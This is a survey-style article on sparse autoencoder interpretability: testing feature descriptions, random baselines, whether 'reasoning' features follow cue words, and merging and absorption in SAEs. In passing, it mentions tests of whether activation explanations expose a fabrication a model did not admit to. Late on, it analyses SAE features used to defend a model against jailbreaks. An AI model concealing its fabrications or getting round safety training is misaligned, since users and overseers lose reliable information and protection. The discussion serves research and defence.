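Five features in layer 18 have descriptions related to coffee: coffee and related terms, coffee-related experiences, cafés and coffee culture, coffee's cultural significance, and drinks such as wine and coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each description and measured how strongly all five features responded, after rescaling the activations to make them comparable. If the descriptions were good guides, the matching feature would respond most strongly to each set of terms, but this happened for only two of the five sets. On the terms for cultural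 significance, the matching feature had a total response of 1.09, compared with 4.16 for the general coffee feature.

The drinks feature depends on the surrounding phrase. It fires after "cup of" and "drank", even when the drink is poison, but not on the word "coffee" alone.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) offers a possible explanation for clusters like this. It proposes that some concepts occupy curved regions of activation space, which an SAE covers with several features. A reader would then need to look at those features together to see their meaning, and a description of one alone might miss that meaning or invent another.

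These are hand-picked examples, and Ronge and colleagues don't estimate how common such errors are. They also found features that worked as described. For example, the general coffee feature in layer 18 responds to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and amplifying it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink.

### Testing several descriptions per feature

One way to check the coffee label is to type in "coffin" and see whether the feature activates. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of check. GPT-5 reads the ten texts that most activate a feature and proposes four descriptions. For each description, it writes a text that should activate the feature, runs the text through the model and the SAE, then accepts, rejects or revises the description based on the result. It can accept more than one, so a feature that bundles two patterns can get a description that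 lists both.

For example, Neuronpedia described a feature from a Qwen model as detecting English contractions with "n't", but it fired only on the ending of "can't", not on "won't" or "don't". Another feature, described as relating to synchronisation in computer programs, fired on locks in Python, C++ and Java code but not on the lock of a door. The experiment supported the view that this feature responds to meaning and ruled out that it merely detects the word "lock".

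Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's single-pass descriptions at four layers in each of three models, using GPT-5 as the explainer for both. They measured how reliably new text written from a description activated the feature, and how well the description predicted activations on held-out text. SAGE did better on the first measure in all 12 comparisons, scoring 0.67 against Neuronpedia's 0.12 at layer 23 of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, for example. The difference was smaller for prediction, where SAGE scored between 0.65 and 0.83 and Neuronpedia between 0.52 and 0.70.

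This is partly expected, because SAGE already writes text to activate features while revising its descriptions. The comparison covered only ten features per layer. SAGE also performed unevenly, scoring only 0.28 on the first measure at layer 23 of the Qwen model.

### Is the description wrong, or the feature?

A low score doesn't reveal whether to rewrite the description or give up on the feature. DECODE helps an expert decide. It displays a feature's activating texts next to descriptions from three language models and their scores. The expert can then conclude that:

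- the feature is well explained;
- the descriptions miss a surface pattern, such as a prefix;
- they miss something about the context, such as the topic or tone;
- the feature fires on texts with no coherent pattern; or
- two features divide a concept between them arbitrarily.

Better descriptions can fix the second and third problems, but the last two come from the SAE.

Three experts used the system on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B. Each labelled a small sample by hand, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Between 45% and 51% of features were classed as well-explained, and 43% to 46% as incoherent. These percentages are rough because the classifier's labels matched a reference set much less closely than the experts' own labels did. One of the researchers had compiled that set of 233 features with help from a language model.

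On the same reference set, a rule that used only automatic measures identified 10% of the incoherent features and classified 58% of them as "well explained". The experts recognised 67% to 87% in their sessions. But the rule accepted average scores as low as 0.35, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a stricter cut-off might have accepted fewer of the incoherent features.

One expert found a feature that fires on words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activates a different feature. Each feature's description was accurate on its own, and the arbitrary boundary between them was visible only when the two were compared. Another expert said surface patterns were easier to overlook than semantic ones. If so, human reviewers may miss the surface patterns that make a "reasoning" label misleading.

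### Describing a feature without its activating texts

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEVerbalizer* that descriptions based on activating texts can miss what a feature makes the model write. To fill this gap, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) proposed output-centric descriptions, which start from the feature's effect on the output, such as the words it makes more likely. These would suit features like the one in Gemma 2 that makes the model write about hair, but they would be less useful for finding out what triggers a feature.

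SAEVerbalizer takes a feature's decoder direction and has a language model put it into words. The method adds the direction to the model's activations while the model reads a fixed request for a description:

h′ = h + αnv

where h is the original activation, v is the decoder direction scaled to length 1, n is the average length of the activations at those positions, and α is a strength, normally 0.2. Meng and colleagues trained the layers after this point on up to 48,000 features with descriptions from Neuronpedia. The trained model can then describe new features without searching a text collection for examples.

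In the best version, based on Gemma 3 27B, 52% of the new descriptions agreed with Neuronpedia's, as judged by a language model. Agreement was 56% on a set with stricter quality requirements. Before training, it was below 3%. Agreement was lower for late layers, at around 25% for layer 53. Neuronpedia's descriptions are also machine-written, so agreement with them doesn't show that a new description is correct, and training on them could pass on their errors.

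Some of the disagreements favour the new method. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer called it "forever", the word that consistently activated it most. But when Meng and colleagues added a direction for love and enthusiasm together with one for coffee, the model wrote "love of coffee". A feature that bundles two unrelated patterns might get a description that blends them into one plausible concept.

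Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2026, describe a whole activation without using SAE features. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that they consist of two language models. A verbalizer V turns an activation h into text, and a reconstructor R turns the text back into an activation. Training makes the reconstruction R(V(h)) as close as possible to h. The text can mention things that nobody thought to look for, and nobody has to interpret a list of examples. But it also contains false claims about the input the model has just processed, and these don't become less frequent with training.

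Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training makes the descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the verbalizer on the whole range of activations that would fit a description, whereas the standard method uses a single best guess. Flow-NLA kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the increase in unsupported details.

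In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested whether the descriptions reveal hidden knowledge, show that a hint misled the model, or expose a fabrication the model didn't admit to. Results on every test improved early in training, but some got worse with longer training. Using several layers and positions, along with changes to reduce false claims, improved the results.

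Accurate reconstruction may also be the wrong goal for an explanation, because a text can contain enough information to identify an activation without explaining why the model behaved as it did. The title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes this distinction.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

Description scores don't reliably measure what a model has learned, because features from a model with random weights can score about as well as features from a trained one. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They used fuzzing to score 100 features from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped. The gap was wider in small models, where the random versions scored lower.

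A further control by Heap and colleagues helps explain this: when they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, scores fell nearly to chance. A network with random weights normally gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can learn to detect a word such as "wait". Features from random networks tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while features from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. Word detectors are easy to describe and their firing is easy to predict, so an SAE full of them can get a high average score.

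Researchers made the same point in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, an online discussion from soon after the result came out. One participant noted that Bricken and colleagues had already trained an SAE on a random one-layer model in 2023. They found detectors for single tokens such as "span" and "file", but could make little sense of the other features. Another participant expected features from random networks to be much worse on inspection, whatever their scores. Heap and colleagues agree that some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but they object to treating a high average score as proof of such computation.

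Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. In one version, they started the decoder directions at random and kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. The average description score was 0.88, against 0.90 for the normal SAE. However, this constraint still let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder was free to learn. The encoder determines when a feature fires, and description scores test only that. When they fixed the encoder directions at random instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. The experiment therefore casts more doubt on using description scores as evidence about decoder directions than on whether SAEs learn meaningful firing patterns.

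The normal SAE and the restricted version also scored similarly on other tests, such as classifying texts with a single feature (0.72 and 0.69). Small differences like this are hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that scores on the standard suite of SAE tests vary more between reruns, and are worse at distinguishing SAEs, than researchers had assumed.

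Other comparisons give mixed results. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect the changes that fine-tuning makes inside a model, then repeated the analysis with 32,768 random directions whose activity was equally sparse. The random directions revealed the changes too, so detecting them is not evidence that the SAE's features are meaningful. In *SAE-Audit* (2026), which predicts the outcomes of clinical trials, SAE features were easier to interpret than an equal number of random directions. But about half of the random directions were active on any given token, so part of the SAE's advantage could come from sparsity alone.

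Some tests do distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares features of an image model with concepts people have marked in pictures of birds and everyday scenes. One of its measures drops almost to zero for an untrained SAE and for random activations. For language models, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points to a test that uses sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model has to complete with "Mary". Controlling the answer through a few features works better with a trained dictionary than with a frozen random decoder. Both tests require researchers to know the relevant concepts in advance, and they often don't when they ask a language model to describe an unfamiliar feature.

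## Testing whether a feature follows the behaviour or its wording

A behaviour and its usual wording appear together in ordinary text, so a description can predict a feature's activity well and still name the wrong one. To find out which one a feature follows, researchers have to write text that contains only one of the two. For a feature described as "step-by-step reasoning", they need passages that use "wait" and similar words without any reasoning, and passages that contain reasoning without those words. Ma and colleagues ran both kinds of test on candidate reasoning features from six language models.

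They set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Ranking by Cohen's d covers the first, *reasoning specificity*, because it selects features that are more active on reasoning than on other text. The experiments test the other two. *Non-spurious correlation* means that the feature ignores stock phrases such as "therefore" in other text, and *semantic invariance* means that it still fires when someone rewords the reasoning.

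### Inserting a feature's favourite words

Token injection means inserting the words that most activate a feature into unrelated text to see whether they alone activate it. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the single tokens, pairs and triples on which it was most active in the reasoning texts. They then compared its activity on 500 unaltered passages of web text and 500 passages with some of these tokens inserted.

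The researchers tried eight ways of inserting tokens strongly associated with a feature into a passage. Four methods inserted three single tokens at the start of the passage, at intervals through it, in place of random words, or in a comma-separated list. The other four inserted pairs or triples of tokens, or added words that often come before a token strongly associated with the feature. Each passage had 64 tokens, so three inserted tokens made up less than 5% of it.

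A feature's class depended on its largest Cohen's d across the eight strategies. For scale, the third column of the table takes a hypothetical feature that is either on or off and fires on 15% of the unaltered passages, and shows roughly how far that share would have to rise. The fourth column gives the full results for one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with 100 candidates chosen on the broader set of questions. The last column gives the totals across the 14 configurations in the main experiments.

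| Class | Cohen's d | Example: 15% rises to at least | Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | All 14 configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 50% | 47 | 614 (44%) |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 36% | 13 | 167 (12%) |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 23% | 18 | 255 (18%) |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | – | 22 | 364 (26%) |

Between 45% and 90% of the candidates in each of these configurations responded to the insertions. Eight further configurations, which bring the total to 22, cover three more models and two other ways of ranking features. They widen the range to between 43% and 96%. (One of them had only 78 candidates instead of 100.)

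The strength of the response depends heavily on the model. In the Gemma 3 models, between 23% and 66% of candidates fell into the top class, compared with at most 8% in the older Gemma 2 models. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, re-ran the procedure on one of the models, a version of Llama trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and got similar results. They found 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes, compared with 46, 12, 19 and 23 originally.

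A feature that responds to inserted words may also respond to reasoning. In the earlier example, the "wait" detector and the bundled feature both fire on 15% of the non-reasoning texts. If a researcher inserts "wait" into all of these texts, both fire on 100% of them, with a d of about 3.4. The two features differ only on reasoning that doesn't contain "wait". Ma and colleagues tested paraphrases only for context-dependent features, so we don't know how many of the 1,036 candidates that responded are bundled rather than pure word detectors.

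The apparent size of the effect also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, inserting words raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, well short of the 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features probably account for much of the match between the means.

Comparing datasets also provides some evidence, without any insertions, that wording and subject matter are important. When Ma and colleagues selected 100 features from the same Gemma 3 layer on each of their two reasoning datasets, the lists shared only 11 to 32 features. A feature that tracked reasoning in general should rank highly on both.

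### Searching for counterexamples

A second test covered up to 20 randomly chosen context-dependent features from each configuration. For each feature, Google's Gemini 3 Pro received the tokens most associated with it and some of the reasoning passages that activated it, and proposed a pattern that the feature might detect. It then wrote five passages that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It also paraphrased passages that strongly activated the feature, with instructions to keep the reasoning and change the wording.

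The thresholds depend on the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. If that activation is 100, a non-reasoning passage counts as a false positive when it scores above 50, and a paraphrase counts as a false negative when it scores below 5. A paraphrase that scores 30 counts as neither. Gemini repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping early if it found three counterexamples of each kind. It then judged whether the feature was genuine.

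It classed none of the 248 features as genuine and 236 as confounds with high confidence. None of the 126 features tested in the other eight configurations passed either.

In the configuration shown in the table, this test was applied to 20 of the 22 context-dependent features, and all 20 failed. One of them, feature 4010, fires on the "I" in "First, I need to". Its activation was about 677 both when the text went on to plan a calculation and when it went on to describe wiping a table. It did not fire on a paraphrase without that opening that worked through the same kind of sum, about a girl who has 6 stamps and loses one. Because the model processes the "I" before "need to", the activation can depend only on "First, I" and any text before it.

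Feature 13167 behaves similarly. Token injection had classified both features as context-dependent, even though they respond to a stock phrase. "Context-dependent" therefore means only that none of the eight kinds of insertion activated the feature.

Other counterexamples are less convincing. For one feature, a supposedly non-reasoning passage describes someone who wants to know whether their car tyres need air, looks up the recommended pressure and works out which tyre seems low. Many readers would call that reasoning about a practical problem. For another feature, the original passage was a plan for answering a question about the ethics of AI, beginning with training data. The paraphrase removed the deliberation and only stated that the risks are greatest when people collect the data, so a true reasoning feature might not have activated on it either.

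### The steering test

Ma and colleagues also amplified the three highest-ranked features in layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B. They added each feature's decoder direction at twice its highest activation on reasoning text and tested the model on competition mathematics problems (AIME 2024) and hard multiple-choice science questions (GPQA Diamond).

| Steered feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
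| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

They summarise this as minimal changes, which seems inconsistent with a fall of 24 points. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so steering at this strength probably damaged the model's answers in general. The experiment didn't include a comparison with random directions, and AIME has only 30 problems. It provides very little evidence about whether the features represent reasoning, and Ma and colleagues don't rely on it. They think a feature that merely makes a model write "wait" could also change its performance.

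### Could a good feature pass?

Taking the largest of eight effects produces few false positives by chance. With 500 passages on each side, a feature unaffected by the insertions would reach a d of 0.2 less than once in 1,000 tries, and so less than once in 100 across all eight strategies. The choice matters more for what the classes mean, because a feature counts as token-driven even if it responds strongly to only one of the eight kinds of insertion. In the one configuration with a breakdown by strategy, placing tokens at the start of the passage had the largest effect for about 70% of features. Models often process the beginning of a text unusually, so position may have contributed.

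The search for counterexamples could be unfair in a similar way. Gemini can try 50 paraphrases over ten rounds, and a feature with only a 5% miss rate has a 46% chance of missing at least three. But the search rarely took that long. Among the 153 features whose number of rounds Ma and colleagues report, 75% needed at most two, so at least three of at most ten paraphrases failed to activate the feature. A feature with a 5% miss rate would miss that many about 1% of the time. Gemini's paraphrases targeted weak points, so these aren't error rates on ordinary text, but most of the features clearly did depend on wording.

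The short passages are a bigger concern. According to the paper, the researchers truncated each reasoning trace to 64 tokens, or about 50 words, which leaves little room for a model to try an approach, run into trouble and go back. If they kept the beginnings, the sample would contain many openings like "First, I need to" and little of the reasoning that follows. Many of the confounds they found are phrases for announcing a plan, which is consistent with this.

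They also don't report running the same tests on a positive control, a feature already known to follow meaning. Without one, we can't tell whether a result of zero out of 374 is due to the features or to the strictness of the procedure. The feature Han and colleagues found for synchronisation in computer programs would be a reasonable choice, since it doesn't merely detect the word "lock". If Gemini could make that feature fail the tests just as easily, the thresholds would need changing. Having people check the counterexamples would also help, since Gemini proposes the pattern, writes the passages and judges the result.

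Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by comparing activations. They leave open the possibility that some features mix cues with reasoning, that a model spreads its reasoning over many features, or that it represents reasoning in a nonlinear way that no single feature could capture. They also offer a theorem about why sparsity favours a stable cue over behaviour that varies in its wording, but their experimental results don't depend on it.

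### The case for reasoning features

Several groups have reported features or directions for reasoning. Galichin and colleagues (2025) ranked features with ReasonScore, which measures how active a feature is on a list of words associated with reasoning. They found features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection in a DeepSeek-R1 model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) treats these features as direct evidence that sparse features can expose a model's reasoning mechanisms.

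In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues read 100 reasoning chains from DeepSeek-R1 and 100 answers from GPT-4o. They noticed that the reasoning models more often expressed uncertainty, tested examples and backtracked, and then looked for directions that control these behaviours. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) treats each SAE decoder direction as a possible "reasoning vector" instead of starting from a list of behaviours.

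The main argument for such features is that steering them changes what a model does, including how long it reasons and how confident it is. Another argument is that a model reads its own output, so writing "wait" may prompt it to check its work. A feature that promotes the word would then contribute to the reasoning. That would justify saying that the feature triggers checking, but it wouldn't show that the feature represents checking. The same feature would presumably also promote "wait" where no checking follows.

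Better performance under steering is weak evidence too. Lin and colleagues steered a DeepSeek-R1 model with one of the features Galichin and colleagues had selected. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, rose from 86.5% to 90.4%. Amplifying a random fifth of all the SAE's features raised it to 90.1%. The comparison is imperfect because one feature was amplified at high strength and thousands at low strength. Still, a gain of this size evidently doesn't require a feature related to reasoning. On Gemma 2 and Qwen models, no group of features Lin and colleagues tried reliably beat the unsteered model.

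The idea that reasoning involves many features at once has more support. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) studies features active both when a model predicts an answer and when it writes out its reasoning. Switching off the whole set lowered the probability of the answer. When the researchers left features for the answer letters A to D out of the set, 99.7% of the effect remained. This rules out the answer letters as the explanation, but the set could still include features for other wording that the question and the reasoning share.

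In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing the most active features in a DeepSeek-R1 model disrupted both its reasoning and its mathematical formatting. The model then wrote longer continuations, with more signs of monitoring its own thinking but less information. The researchers conclude that coordinated features, rather than a separate module, maintain the reasoning. This complicates describing features, because an intervention that impairs reasoning may also impair formatting, and a count of phrases like "let me check" could rise while the reasoning gets worse.

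So the two sides partly apply different standards, one for changing reasoning and the other for detecting it. Ma and colleagues accept that SAE features can be useful for changing what a model does.

### Measuring failure rates on fixed passages

A few counterexamples show that a feature can fail, but not how often. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured rates instead. They studied five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking. For each kind, they had a language model write 500 passages of about 300 to 400 words. They used 400 to choose a feature and kept 100 for testing. Before testing, they set a firing threshold that at most 5% of general web documents exceeded.

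The language model then rewrote each test passage in two ways. One version kept the reasoning but removed the familiar cue words. The other kept cue words and the topic but described different events without that kind of reasoning. A separate review rejected failed rewrites before anyone scored the features. Since every SAE was tested on the same passages with its threshold already fixed, nobody could keep searching for passages until a particular feature failed.

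For backtracking, features from two SAEs that work token by token detected fewer than 5% of the passages without cues. A feature from an SAE that encodes the average activation over a whole passage detected 66%, which is the closest any feature in this literature comes to passing the test. This suggests that a feature can follow backtracking when the wording changes, although this one missed about a third of the cases.

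The combined results for all five kinds of reasoning are weaker. Wang and colleagues average two rates: how often a feature detects reasoning without cues, and how often it ignores cues without reasoning. A feature that never fired would get 0% on the first and 100% on the second, for a score of 50%. The two token-level SAEs scored 46.6% and 25.9%, both below the 50% that a feature that never fired would get. Three versions of a passage-level SAE scored between 59.2% and 64.0%.

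The passages without reasoning also gave the new method some advantage, because they had to include words that strongly activated the token-level SAEs' features but did not have to include words that activated the passage-level ones. A fairer test would include words that strongly activate each feature being compared.

### How much of the text a feature reads

Lin and colleagues propose a measure that needs neither rewritten passages nor a language model as judge. They call it feature nonlocality, and it shows whether a feature's activity depends on one or two tokens or on many. Suppose a feature has the value z at token T. For each token t up to and including T, they calculate how much z would change if the token's input vector x changed slightly:

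Jₜ = ‖∂z/∂xₜ‖²

They turn these influences into shares that add up to 1, and take the entropy of the shares:

pₜ = Jₜ / (J₁ + J₂ + … + J_T)

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_T log₂ p_T)

The result is in bits. It is zero if a single token has all the influence, and highest if every token has an equal share. It is usually averaged over the 32 passages where the feature fires most strongly. Each passage has up to 128 tokens, so the maximum is 7 bits.

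In an eight-token passage ending in "wait", a "wait" detector might get 90% of its influence from the word itself and 10% from the token before it. The entropy H of that distribution is 0.14 + 0.33, or about 0.47 bits. For a reasoning feature that draws equally on all eight tokens, H is log₂ 8, or 3 bits.

A bundled feature might score 0.47 bits on passages where "wait" activates it and 3 bits where reasoning does. If the passages are evenly split, the average is about 1.7 bits, which looks like an ordinary feature with a moderate reach. If "wait" produces the strongest activations, the 32 passages may not include the other pattern. It therefore helps to check the scores of individual passages and to include some with weaker activations.

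In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" has a nonlocality of about 1 bit, and one for expressions of uncertainty has about 5 bits. The descriptions alone don't reveal this difference. The uncertainty feature's description refers to conditional language and uncertainty, and another feature in the layer has a very similar description, about conditional language that indicates possibility, but a nonlocality of only 1.4 bits. That feature may need little more than a word such as "might" to activate.

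To check the nonlocality measure against the tests of Ma and colleagues, Lin and colleagues calculated it for candidate reasoning features from four layers of the DeepSeek model. Features with higher nonlocality responded less to inserted words, with rank correlations between −0.39 and −0.46. When a context-dependent feature was paired with a token-driven one, it had the higher nonlocality in 73% to 84% of pairs, depending on the layer. But the averages for the two classes were close, at 4.68 and 4.38 bits in layer 19, so no cut-off would separate them cleanly.

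The paraphrase test used two versions of each activating passage, one that kept the meaning in new words and one that kept the words but shuffled their order. A feature that follows meaning should retain more of its activity on the paraphrase than on the shuffled version. This difference rose with nonlocality, but the correlation was only 0.27 across 96 features. It also tended to be larger for context-dependent features than for token-driven ones, so the two kinds of test agree to some extent.

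Nonlocality works better for choosing which features to examine than for deciding what they mean, because a feature can depend on a whole passage and still respond to something superficial, such as the passage's layout or language. ReasonScore, which chooses features by their response to a list of cue words, had a slightly negative correlation with nonlocality (−0.21), so choosing features this way evidently doesn't favour those that depend on a lot of context.

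A second experiment applied the measure to 25 features that other researchers had selected for defending a model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its safety training. Of these, 21 had a nonlocality of zero. They fired almost only on the first token of a plain harmful request, where there is no earlier text. Steering with these 21 produced nearly all the improvement in the model's defences, while steering with the other four had almost no effect.

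The defence worked, but a description such as "recognises harmful requests" would have been wrong for most of its features. The likely cause is an unmatched contrast set. The original researchers compared plain requests with the same requests inside a longer prompt, so the position of the request differed too.

### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with easy tests that can quickly rule out a description, and to leave interventions until last. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) takes this approach with features that predict a model's mistakes on multiple-choice questions, screening them for artefacts before switching them off or amplifying them. Random features need to go through the same steps. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), on using SAE features to suppress personal information, includes a similar control because random features have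 matched trained ones on several kinds of test.

| Step | Test | Result that counts against the description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fix the feature, its description and a firing threshold, then try fresh texts that match in topic, length and format | The feature fires about as often without the behaviour |
| 2 | Calculate nonlocality for individual passages | One or two tokens have nearly all the influence, although a reader would need the whole passage to recognise the behaviour |
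| 3 | Insert the feature's favourite words and phrases into unrelated text | It fires on many of the altered passages |
| 4 | Write natural passages that use the cue words without the behaviour | It fires on many of them |
| 5 | Reword passages to remove the cues, and have people check that the behaviour is still there | It falls silent on many of them |
| 6 | Shuffle the words of passages that activate the feature | It keeps as much activity as it does on reworded passages |
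| 7 | Repeat steps 1 to 6 with random features and with one known to follow meaning | The random features do as well |
| 8 | Turn the feature up and down within its normal range, and do the same with random directions | Only the cue words change, or random directions have the same effect |

If the feature known to follow meaning also fails, the test is probably at fault. Results are more useful as rates than as a pass or fail. Suppose a "reasoning" feature fires on 90% of passages about waiting for a bus and on 80% of reasoning passages without "wait". The feature bundles two patterns, and an accurate description would name both. If it fired on only 3% of those reasoning passages, the description should mention only the word "wait".

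## Why one feature comes to carry several patterns

A feature may fire both on reasoning and on the word "wait" because joining these patterns lowered the SAE's training loss, in which case another SAE might separate them. Or the language model itself may store the patterns together, in which case the feature is accurate. Several mechanisms could lead an SAE to join or divide patterns, and researchers can often test which one is responsible because they affect a feature's firing and its decoder direction differently.

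### Merging patterns that usually occur together

Suppose a model's activations contain one direction for the word "wait" and another, at right angles to it, for checking a step. Each has a strength of 1 when present. Suppose also that an SAE is trained to minimize the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty of 0.2 times the sum of its feature values. Its decoder directions have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the feature values tiny and the directions long.

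When a feature's direction matches a pattern, the loss is lowest if the feature fires at 0.1 below the pattern's strength. With one feature per pattern, each fires at 0.9 and adds 0.01 in error and 0.18 in penalty, for a loss of 0.19. A merged feature points halfway between the two patterns. When both are present, their sum points in the same direction as the merged feature and has a length of √2, or about 1.414. The merged feature then fires at 1.314, and the loss is 0.273, compared with 0.380 for two separate features. When only one pattern is present, the merged feature points 45 degrees away from it and misses half of its squared length, so the loss is 0.631.

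| Features available | Both patterns present | Only one present |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate features | 0.380 | 0.190 |
| One merged feature | 0.273 | 0.631 |
| All three | 0.273 | 0.190 |

Merging lowers the loss by 0.107 on each input with both patterns and raises it by 0.441 on each input with only one. It therefore reduces the total loss if less than about 20% of the inputs with at least one of the patterns contain only one. This threshold is only illustrative, because it depends on the penalty, the strength of the patterns and the angle between them. Merging also frees a feature for some other pattern, a benefit that this calculation leaves out.

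A larger dictionary doesn't necessarily remove the merged feature. As the last row shows, an SAE with room for all three features incurs the lower penalty in both cases. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) mentions an example from earlier work by Till, in which an SAE might learn a "red triangle" feature alongside its "red" and "triangle" features.

In the small dictionary, the merged feature fires on either pattern alone, at a little under half the strength it has when both are present. So inserting "wait" into unrelated text would activate it moderately, as would reasoning without the word. In the larger dictionary, the merged feature fires only when both patterns occur together.

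Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use an example to explain why merging has limits in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might invent the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, they would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", so "tree" and "sidewalk" would have been better choices. This agrees with the arithmetic, in which merging stops helping once the patterns appear apart often enough. But if two patterns always occur together in the training text, no SAE trained on it can separate them.

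### Keeping the cue and losing the rest

The merging example treats checking a step as a single direction. Ma and colleagues consider a behaviour that can take many forms but usually comes with the same cue. They write the activation as

h = av + bg

where v is the direction of the cue and a is its strength. The vector g stands for everything else about the reasoning. It is random, spread evenly over n other directions, with an average squared length of 1, and b is its strength.

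They then assume an ideal decoder, with one direction for the cue and one for each of the n others, all at right angles. Without a penalty, this decoder could reconstruct h exactly. An L1 penalty of λ moves every feature value towards zero by λ/2 and removes those that are smaller than this. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. For the rest, the theorem states that the expected energy that survives is at most

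b² √(2/π) exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

With a penalty of 0.2 and both strengths equal to 1, the cue keeps a value of 0.9 and 81% of its energy. If the behaviour is spread over 100 directions, its typical value along each is 0.1, which is no more than the penalty subtracts, and it keeps at most 48% of its energy. Over 900 directions, the typical value is 0.033 and the behaviour keeps at most 0.3%. The exact formula in the proof gives about 15% and 0.04%.

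A similar result holds for TopK SAEs. A TopK SAE keeps only the K largest values, so it retains the cue in full unless at least K other values exceed it. With K = 10 and 900 other directions, it keeps at most 19% of the remaining energy.

Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and its assumptions are strong. It assumes that g has no preferred direction, so the cue is the only thing all reasoning passages share. If checking a step had a stable direction, an SAE could keep it as easily as it keeps "wait". The theorem therefore explains what happens if reasoning has no such direction, but doesn't show that it has none. Wang and colleagues' passage-level feature often detected backtracking without cue words, which suggests that backtracking does have some common direction, at least in activations averaged over a passage. Most SAEs train on isolated tokens,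 which may make such a direction harder to find.

This mechanism by itself produces a feature that detects only the word "wait". The SAE either drops the reasoning from its reconstruction or spreads it over many weak features, and the bundling happens when someone labels the "wait" feature "reasoning". To test whether the SAE has dropped the reasoning, researchers can train a probe (a simple classifier) to recognise reasoning in passages without cue words. If the probe works on the model's activations but fails on the SAE's reconstructions of them, the SAE has discarded the information about reasoning.

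### Absorption

In absorption, a specific feature takes over some of the cases that a general feature should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in Gemma 2 2B. One SAE feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a feature for that word fired instead.

The researchers checked that the second feature had taken over the general feature's role. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction that a probe had found, about a fifth of the general feature's similarity. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of that direction to the activation. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its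 decoder direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

Absorption happens because the pressure towards sparsity favours it whenever one pattern implies another. "Short" always starts with S, so a feature that writes both patterns at once never adds the initial-S pattern wrongly, and the general feature handles the other words that start with S. With the numbers from the merging example, the loss is 0.273 for "short" and 0.190 for other words that start with S. The SAE gets the benefit of merging without the drawback, even if "short" is rare.

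Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data made from four patterns. When the patterns occurred independently, the SAE learned one clean feature for each. When one pattern (the specific one) occurred only with another (the general one), the general pattern's feature stopped firing whenever the specific pattern was present, and the specific pattern's feature had a decoder direction that combined both patterns.

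"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every language-model SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones. Absorption was more common in SAEs that were larger or allowed fewer active features. The paper probably underestimates how often it occurs, because it counts a case only if the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

Not all splitting causes this problem. The same study found two features for words that start with L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. Together they covered the concept well, and both were easy to identify.

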